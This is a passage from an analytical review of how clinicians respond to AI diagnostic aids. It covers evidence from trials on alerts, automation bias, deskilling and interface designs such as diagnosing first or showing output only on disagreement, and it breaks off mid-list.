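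Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is correct only for the adjusted odds, since the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

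The adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and only 401 to the other. If treatment failed for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it at one clinic, and for 1% and 0.75% at another, the tool would be helping at both. But its overall failure rate could still look worse if most of its patients came from the first clinic.

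Clinicians' decisions did appear to improve. Independent family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating with AI Consult were 74% higher for the diagnosis (28% to 136%) and 71% higher for the treatment plan (25% to 134%). As in the earlier study, the reviewers based their ratings on the written record.

Better decisions might not lead to fewer treatment failures within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. A child with a viral infection will usually recover whether the clinician calls it a virus or wrongly prescribes an antibiotic. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. A patient whose high blood pressure goes untreated may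 feel well for years before having a stroke.

A hypothetical example shows how small the effect on treatment failure could be. Suppose clinicians misdiagnose 350 of every 1,000 patients without the tool and 290 with it, and 2% of misdiagnosed patients have a treatment failure within two weeks because of the mistake. Misdiagnosis would then cause 7 failures per 1,000 patients without the tool and about 6 with it. If another 13 patients per 1,000 would fail treatment whatever the diagnosis, the overall failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.9%. A trial would need roughly 400,000 patients to detect this reliably, and more after allowing for differences between clinicians.

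Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it can rule out a very large benefit but not a modest one. They estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. For rarer outcomes such as hospitalisation and death, they say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care outside Penda after receiving inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Some may have wanted an antibiotic and been satisfied when they got one. A tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve treatment and still lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

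The tool may also have changed the notes more than the care. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool's use. The typical consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult spent about three minutes longer with each patient than those without it, apparently in part to deal with alerts. The two studies may have measured time differently, but the similar consultation times in the trial are consistent with clinicians acting less on the alerts.

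A review of 1,000 red alerts partly supports that reading. The expert panel judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases, so even if the panel objected to all of those, it must also have found at least 484 of the other responses unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians acted on only part of it. If an alert recommends testing a child for anaemia and rechecking their breathing, a busy clinician might do only one. Counting only ignored alerts would miss this kind of under-reliance.

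### Computer readings on electrocardiograms

The computer's reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG) usually appears above the trace, so the doctor sees it before interpreting the trace herself unless she deliberately covers it. This is true even if she already suspects a heart problem from the patient's symptoms.

The most direct experiment was published in 2003. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked hospital residents to read ECGs with and without the computer's reading, and compared the residents' answers with cardiologists' answers.

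| | Without the computer's reading | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings interpreted correctly, all ECGs | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Findings interpreted correctly, computer right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Findings interpreted correctly, computer wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreed with the computer's wrong reading | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Correct computer readings clearly helped residents. The 8-point drop in accuracy from incorrect readings could be due to chance, but residents agreed with the computer's mistakes about twice as often when they could see them. Accuracy may have fallen by less than agreement rose because a resident can adopt one wrong finding and still interpret the rest of the trace correctly. Many of the residents who adopted the mistake might also have misread that part of the trace in some other way without the computer's reading.

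The experiment is good evidence that a wrong computer reading influences inexperienced doctors, though the results with the reading hidden show that about a third of them would have made the same mistake anyway. It doesn't show that the reading should come later, because no group read the trace before seeing the computer's answer.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers the routine care records of 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECGs the computer had labelled with one of these two rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 patients, and the doctor failed to correct it for 36 of them. As a result, twelve patients were given unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. These figures don't measure over-reliance, because the records can't show in how many of the 36 cases the doctor would have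 read the ECG correctly without the label.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. But physicians with more than 36 years' experience changed only 28.4%, so the rate did not rise steadily with experience. These rates don't distinguish corrections from changes that introduced an error or merely added detail.

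### Does a sepsis alert arrive before suspicion?

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics quickly, so an alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. The alert may only confirm her suspicion if she has already ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and may only interrupt her if she has already given antibiotics.

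Many evaluations count an alert as a success if it comes at any time before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) also looked at treatment. The study tested a model made by Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, at the University of Michigan's hospital.

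| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Model raised an alert and the patient developed sepsis | 843 |
| As above, and clinicians had not given antibiotics in good time | 183 |

The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and 88% of stays with an alert did not involve sepsis. Only about one in 38 stays with an alert involved sepsis that clinicians had been slow to treat. This last figure matters most for an unprompted alert, and the usual measures of accuracy don't include it.

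In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated how often the Epic model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't (chance would give 50%). The figure was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture.

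The most likely explanation is that the model had partly learned to detect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A record with a blood culture and an order for antibiotics looks like that of a patient with sepsis because a doctor already thinks the patient has it. An alert based on such information isn't independent evidence, so a doctor who takes it as confirmation is counting her own judgement twice. These results concern one supplier's model at the time, and later versions and other systems may do better.

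TREWS, a sepsis warning system used in five American hospitals, is a more encouraging example. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received any antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were.

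This study shows that alerts can come before treatment. It is weaker evidence that they saved lives, because clinicians were not randomly assigned to confirm them. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would probably confirm the alert quickly, but would probably have treated the patient quickly even without it. Sepsis may also be harder to recognise in patients with unusual symptoms, who may be more likely to die, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this.

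In a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on sepsis alerts in 45 wards at randomly chosen times and studied about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (7% to 23%). The system used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state instead of a learned model. The trial is good evidence that an unprompted alert can help hospital patients, but it doesn't show how often the alert came before a clinician's own suspicion.

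### Ignored alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they become more frequent. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The rates for diagnostic alerts can differ considerably. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

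Rejecting an alert is often the right decision. A doctor who dismissed every alert from the Epic model in Michigan would have been right about 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed the few that could have helped. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether clinicians rely too little on the software. The Kenyan trial is much better evidence of under-reliance because its panel checked both the advice and the response to it.

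Repeated reminders seem to reduce clinicians' acceptance more than a heavy workload does. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied reminders in primary care. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no sign that workload itself had an effect. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may also have differed in other ways, such as having patients with more illnesses.

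Penda encountered a version of this problem while testing AI Consult. If a red alert about an earlier section appeared while a clinician was still typing, the software checked her unfinished entry when she acknowledged the alert, which could produce another red alert. Penda's engineers changed the trigger so that acknowledging one alert no longer set off another.

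## Effects of repeated exposure on trust and unaided skill

Over the years, a GP who sees a suggested diagnosis in every consultation might learn which suggestions to doubt, such as "muscle strain" for a patient who has just had an operation. She might also get worse at diagnosing chest pain when the software is down. Most experiments so far have tested how clinicians respond to suggestions over only a session or two, which is too short to show either effect.

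### Learning from outcomes

A clinician can learn to distrust a system only if she finds out when it was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to choose treatments for an invented disease, not to diagnose it, and gave them an outcome immediately after every decision.

The 223 physicians took part online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each saw 60 fictional patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

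Finally, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
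| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

After 60 outcomes, physicians still believed in a difference that didn't exist. They rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who gave higher ratings didn't follow the labels significantly more, which is another reason not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of reliance.

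In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the evidence misleading. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. The drug worked, so about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would have recovered. A physician with only a rough impression of each group's recovery rate would have thought the labels were right. A difference in recovery rates can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered whether or not they got the drug. But a physician would still have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and only 8 in the second, and may have remembered those patients.

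The same thing can happen in diagnosis. If the GP accepts "muscle strain" and doesn't order a scan, she may never learn that her patient had a clot. She also has to wait days or weeks for most outcomes, if she hears about them at all. But she knows a lot about chest pain, whereas the physicians in the experiment had never heard of the disease or the drug. Vinas and colleagues accept that it might have been sensible for the physicians to defer to the labels, since nobody had told them that the AI was untested.

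The ratings may also exaggerate the mistake. Both ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, so some physicians may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. But the gap between the groups would be wrong under that definition too.

The labels appeared unprompted before every decision, so the experiments are good evidence that physicians can keep believing an early label even when outcomes contradict it. They don't show that a later label would do less harm, because no physician decided before seeing one. They also don't show that the problem is specific to AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet volunteers without describing the labels as AI-based.

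### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning from the software

An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes "deskilling" among experienced clinicians from "never skilling" and "misskilling" among the next generation. An experienced GP has lost skill if she could once recognise an embolism unaided but no longer can. A trainee who always has the answer on her screen may never acquire the skill, or may learn the software's mistakes. Or she may learn from the software as she would from a good colleague, and become better at diagnosing without it than if she had never used it.

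To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test experienced clinicians without AI before and after they start using it. To detect weaker learning, they have to compare trainees who use AI with trainees who learned without it, because a trainee can improve every month and still learn less than she would have without AI. Results with the AI switched on can't establish either effect. The fall in red alerts at the Kenyan clinics, for example, could mean that clinicians had learned from AI Consult or just that they had learned what to write in the record to avoid an alert.

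### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the live video, unprompted, while the doctor searches the bowel. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

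In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI exposure in a model that included the patients' age and sex.

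A comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The fall in adenoma detection is large enough to take seriously, but something other than AI could have caused it. The patients before and after were different people, and factors besides age and sex affect whether someone has an adenoma. The study did not compare these centres with others that continued without AI over the same months. It ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, so an unusually good autumn or bad winter could have produced much of the difference.

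Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, mentions that the centres used random assignment after introducing AI. This would stop doctors from saving the AI for particular patients, but it can't make winter patients comparable with autumn patients. Budzyń and colleagues stress the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing. Interpretations of the wider evidence also conflict. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as reassuring.

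Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen might search less carefully on days without them, but still be able to search as well as ever if she tried. A reminder might fix carelessness, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. Researchers could distinguish the two by following the same doctors through several weeks without AI.

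Deskilling would also make the software look better than it is. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28% of patients before she used AI, and now finds them in 30% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing her current results with and without AI would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although her detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than it was before she started using it.

AI marks shown during the search could plausibly erode a doctor's skill more than marks shown afterward, since she would get less practice searching alone. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't compare the two, so their study can't show whether timing matters.

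### Learning to read lung scans with AI

The most encouraging evidence comes from two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, reported in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The participants were medical master's students who had never learned to read scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, they judged whether each of 30 chest CT scans showed lung cancer. Half of the scans did. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, described its features and gave a probability of cancer. On its own, the AI was right on 25 of the 30.

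In the first experiment, He and colleagues randomly assigned 336 students to have the AI's output in the workshop, the test, both or neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Accuracy | Change in share of cancers caught (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | |
| No | Yes | 75% | −9 |
| Yes | No | 71% | −5 |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | +5 |

The AI clearly raised accuracy while students were using it. Students who had seen it only in the workshop also did slightly better without it than those who had never seen it, although the interval for that gain runs from 0 to 6 points. Accuracy hides a drawback, however. Students who had the AI in only one phase raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer cancers. (The −5 and +5 in the table could both be chance.)

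The second experiment, with 240 other students, tested learning more directly. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans of the test, another saw only its outlines and probabilities in the workshop, and a third never saw it. All three groups read the last 15 scans unaided. The first group got 88% right, compared with 78% for the group that never saw the AI, a difference of 10 points (6 to 14). The workshop group got 82%. The first group also caught 10 points more of the cancers, so its higher accuracy didn't come only from suspecting cancer less often.

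Students therefore learned something from the AI that lasted at least until the next 15 scans. This is consistent with the colonoscopy study, because complete beginners have much to learn and no skill to lose. An experienced radiologist might gain little from the same output. The experiments can't show whether students who trained with AI for years would end up better or worse than those who trained without it.

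The study by He and colleagues offers a little evidence about learning when to distrust the AI. Among students who had the AI in the test, those who had also seen it in the workshop departed from its correct answers less often than the others (16% compared with 23%), and from its wrong answers about as often (65% compared with 67%). So the workshop seems to have made students more willing to accept good advice without making them noticeably more willing to accept bad advice. But the wrong answers came from only five scans, and He and colleagues don't report how often unaided students got those five right.

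### Sound and misleading explanations

Software can also teach students badly. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical placements. A third received no explanations, a third received correct AI-generated ones, and a third received explanations that used some true premises to argue for a particular wrong answer. Solan (2026) gives the results in the news report *Study*.

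| | No explanation | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the planted error | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Confidence (1–3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The fall in accuracy from 21% to 9% understates how strongly the misleading explanations affected students. Multiplying the shares in the first two rows suggests that students chose the planted error on roughly 20% of questions without an explanation and 64% with a misleading one. Accuracy started at 21%, so it couldn't have fallen by as much as errors of this kind rose. On the questions where the explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students with a misleading explanation chose the planted error, compared with 18% without one.

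Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer use their confidence to judge when to ask for help.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from misleading explanations is larger and more robust than the benefit from correct ones. They show the harm convincingly, but it is puzzling that correct explanations helped so little. Misleading explanations moved students 44 points towards a wrong answer, so correct ones should have moved them more than 2 points towards the right one. Khanna and colleagues, who studied more advanced students, found that explanations helped about as much when the AI was right as they hurt when it was wrong. The correct explanations in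 Teng's trial may have been too hard for beginners, or may have pointed less plainly to one of the options. Solan notes that the published version was an unedited early manuscript.

The trial shows that students are vulnerable to misskilling, but not that it happened, because they saw the explanations alongside the questions and took no later test without them. No group answered first and then read the explanation, so the trial can't show whether that order would have protected students.

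Ong and colleagues contrast the trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical placements. Students who used diagnostic AI more, under senior clinicians' supervision, later reported greater knowledge of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference between the two results. It might, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI more or less. They also rated themselves, and students who say they think critically about AI may still accept an incorrect AI suggestion.

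### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

A hospital usually buys one system for everyone, so the system's mistakes can reach both a doctor and the colleague she consults. In a hypothetical example, two radiologists each read the same 100 mammograms from patients with cancer.

| | Without software | With the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed by each radiologist | 20 | 15 |
| Cancers missed by both | 4 | 10 |

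Without software, the two radiologists' errors are independent, so the second misses 4 of the 20 cancers that the first missed. With software, each radiologist improves, but both tend to miss the cancers that it leaves unmarked. As a result, 10 cancers are missed by both radiologists instead of 4. Because they agree on those 10, nobody calls in a third reader.

He and colleagues checked for this effect by simulating groups of three students who decided by majority vote. They compared each group's accuracy with what it would have been if the students' errors had been independent. If three students are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.32² × 0.68 + 0.32³, or about 24%, so the group should be right about 76% of the time.

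| First experiment | One student | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| AI in the workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| AI in the test only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| AI in both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Students who never saw the AI made many of the same mistakes as one another, so a second and third opinion added only 2 points. When students had the AI in the test, their errors were closer to independent and the group gained 8 points. He and colleagues suggest that using the AI helped students develop their own ways of reading scans. A simpler possibility is that it helped them avoid mistakes on scans that nearly everyone had misread.

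This result depends on how often students rejected the AI's mistakes. If every student had always copied the AI, they would all have been wrong on the same five scans, and a group of three would have been right 83% of the time, the same as each member alone. Clinicians who follow the AI more readily than these students did would therefore share more of its errors.

The second experiment provides less clear evidence on whether errors remained diverse after the AI was removed. Among students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans, groups of three were wrong on 7% of the remaining scans, compared with 4% if their errors had been independent. For students who never saw the AI, the figures were 18% and 13%. The gap was smaller in the AI group (3 points rather than 5), but that group also made fewer errors, and its gap was larger relative to the independent rate.

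In the first experiment, the students who had the AI during the test never had to commit to an answer before seeing its output, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the output later would have kept their errors more varied. Fogliato and colleagues found higher agreement among one-step readers, which is more direct evidence. But readers can agree on right answers as well as wrong ones, so this doesn't show how many errors a second reader would have caught.

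## Ways to protect the clinician's independent judgement

Designers have tried five main ways to stop an AI suggestion from replacing a clinician's own reasoning. The software can make her record a diagnosis before it shows its suggestion, or show the suggestion only if it differs from her diagnosis. It can hide suggestions that are likely to mislead her, or show every suggestion with either an indication of its accuracy or an explanation. These last two methods can help her evaluate a suggestion, but they don't make her judgement independent, because she may see the suggestion before forming her own view.

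### Recording a provisional diagnosis

The software can hide its output until the clinician enters a diagnosis. It can also store that entry so the hospital can later compare the clinician's diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's answer. The trials by Yin and Everett had conflicting results on whether diagnosing first makes clinicians more accurate.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two orders in a larger group. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Everyone answered twice, so neither group had an extra look. The human-first group saw the photograph alone and then with the AI's answer. The AI-first group saw both together, then reconsidered with the AI's answer hidden. The accuracy of the groups' final leading diagnoses differed by about 2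 percentage points, with an interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

Xu and colleagues still call their results clear evidence for a human-first workflow. They report that with AI-first, outcomes were worse when the AI was wrong, and more physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher with AI-first.

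This is a poor measure of deference for such a hard task. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI had got wrong, and physicians working alone gave the right leading diagnosis 11.5% of the time. If those images were about as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had roughly a three in four chance of misdiagnosing them all and being counted as deferential. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for requiring clinicians to make their own diagnosis first.

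Requiring clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion may not add much time, since Fogliato and colleagues found no clear delay when radiologists had to answer first. But clinicians must then reconcile the two opinions themselves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the chatbot did part of this work.

### Placeholders and late hypotheses

A busy clinician can easily get around a rule that she must record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Suppose a GP is running late when a man with chest pain sits down. The software won't show its suggestion until she fills in the diagnosis field, so she types "chest pain" and presses enter. The AI suggests a muscle strain. She now questions and examines him with that suggestion in mind, as she would if the software had shown it at the start, but the record shows that she diagnosed him before seeing it.

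A false record of the clinician's initial diagnosis can also make the software look much better than it is. In a hypothetical audit, a clinician enters a placeholder diagnosis in 40 cases and copies the AI's answer every time.

| If she had made a real diagnosis first | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both she and the AI right | 24 |
| Only the AI right | 8 |
| Only she right | 4 |
| Both wrong | 4 |

The clinician would have been right in 28 cases alone and is right in 32 with the AI, which corrected her in 8 cases and misled her in 4. But the audit counts all 40 placeholders as wrong first answers, so it records 32 corrections by the AI and no over-reliance.

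A plausible placeholder diagnosis could do more harm than a vague one. If a clinician types "muscle strain" because it is the quickest diagnosis to enter, a chatbot that receives her entry may repeat it, and she may take this as confirmation.

Software could reject a symptom entered as a diagnosis, or prompt the clinician for one finding that supports the diagnosis and one that doesn't fit. But every extra field adds work and gives clinicians another reason to fill it in carelessly. Doctors in the Isabel trial found the existing entry step cumbersome, and six physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues didn't always follow instructions to consult the AI only after making their own assessment. A hospital might do better to require a diagnosis before showing AI suggestions only where a wrong answer is especially dangerous, as with chest pain. Nobody knows how often clinicians would enter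 placeholder diagnoses in routine care.

Even clinicians who follow the rule and commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions lose any benefit from seeing possible diagnoses early. In the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs saw a list before their first question, so "pulmonary embolism" could still prompt them to ask about recent surgery. A GP who must commit first sees the suggestions only after she has chosen her questions and interpreted the answers.

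A compromise would be to show an unranked list of possible diagnoses or a few suggested questions at the start, then ask for the clinician's diagnosis, and only then reveal which diagnosis the AI favours. The list might influence her recorded answer, so it would not be fully independent, but she would at least have weighed the evidence without knowing the AI's conclusion. No trial described here has tested this sequence.

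### Showing output only on disagreement

Software that shows its answer only when it differs from the clinician's interrupts her less often and can't influence her before she has given her own. The safety net in German breast screening works in a similar way, but the study of it didn't compare this approach with showing the same output from the start.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, but not with clinicians. Their 86 participants, who lived in Germany and were recruited online, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. Participants judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the AI's verdict beside the photographs. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, then could change their answer.

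The published percentages imply the following error rates. The first column shows participants' initial answers in the disagreement-only condition.

| Wrong answers, as a share of all decisions | Before any advice | Verdict shown with the faces | After verdicts shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant wrong | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Total | 11.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

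Both ways of showing the verdict reduced errors, and the difference of less than one point between them could be due to chance.

Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% of decisions with concurrent display to 0.9% with disagreement-only display. The comparison is misleading because the 2.1% includes mistakes that participants would have made anyway, while the 0.9% excludes cases where a participant made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no verdict. Adding those cases gives the 2.8% in the table. When the AI was wrong, participants were significantly less accurate with disagreement-only display than with concurrent display.

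Contradictions, right or wrong, therefore seem to have been more persuasive than verdicts shown from the start. Participants changed their answer after 44% of contradictions, which helped overall because about 64% of the contradictions were right. With a less accurate AI, the same willingness to switch could have done more harm than good.

Shared mistakes could be a bigger problem in medicine. Participants initially made the same mistake as the AI on 26% of the pairs it got wrong, whereas physicians in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion matched it 40% of the time. Disagreement-only display would have shown them nothing in those cases. A GP who enters "muscle strain" and gets no alert may feel she has had a second opinion, although she and the AI have both missed the embolism.

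The software also needs a rule for what counts as disagreement between the clinician's diagnosis and the AI's. In face matching, two faces either match or don't, but "muscle strain" and "rib injury" are different diagnoses that might lead to the same treatment. If the software flags every such difference, clinicians will soon have many alerts to dismiss.

In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people decide whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs, and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. Giving people the choice thus led them to consult the AI less often, but didn't protect them from its mistakes when they did.

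### Hiding output that is likely to mislead

Software can also withhold an answer that is more likely to mislead the clinician than to correct her. Researchers at a Beijing hospital explored this in a 2023 experiment on diagnosing tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed 200 knee MRI scans with and without an AI's answer, in random order and with two weeks between the two rounds.

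The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But clinicians made 290 errors with the AI, and in 132 of these they had been right without it and the AI was wrong. This is only 1.7% of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, but about 24% of the readings in which over-reliance was possible. (Some clinicians might have changed their minds over two weeks even without AI.)

The AI's raw output was a number from 0 to 1 that estimated the likelihood of a tear. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict when that output would correct clinicians and when it would mislead them. It was more likely to mislead them when it fell between about 0.10 and 0.88, as it did for 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated the effect of hiding the AI's answer for those scans by substituting each clinician's unaided diagnosis.

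| | All answers shown | Answers on 16 scans hidden (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's wrong answers corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Clinician's right answers lost | 132 | 77 |
| All errors | 290 | 265 |

Hiding 8% of the answers avoided 42% of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician, and lost only 3% of the cases in which it corrected one. Total errors fell much less, from 3.6% of readings to 3.3%. The remaining 77 misleading answers were not hidden because the AI was more confident in them, and hiding answers based on the AI's uncertainty can't protect clinicians from mistakes of this kind.

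These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the range using the same readings they tested it on, so it may work less well on new scans. The best range also depended on expertise. It ran from about 0.03 to 0.79 for sports medicine specialists and from 0.13 to 0.89 for clinicians without that training. A hospital might therefore have to set different limits for different staff.

The simulation also assumes that a clinician who sees a blank behaves as though the AI didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. In it, 259 clinicians diagnosed patients and chose treatments with no AI, with every AI prediction, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but increased false negatives, in which a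 clinician misses a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken a blank to mean that the AI had found nothing worrying. If so, software that hides an answer should at least state that it has made no judgement, though this might not prevent the problem.

Some poor predictions have low uncertainty, so some researchers use a second model to decide which predictions to hide from clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied this approach as a remedy for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. They conclude that it can improve the joint performance of people and AI, but clinicians treating those patients would get less help from the software.

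### Accuracy cues

The software can mark a doubtful answer as doubtful instead of hiding it. The Beijing researchers had already tried a simple version of this, showing clinicians a confidence level with every answer after warning them not to rely on the AI when that level was low. The clinicians still followed wrong answers that were marked low-confidence, and all those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

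*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a more elaborate cue. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 when they wished. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. Half the physicians...

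or close to half, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations
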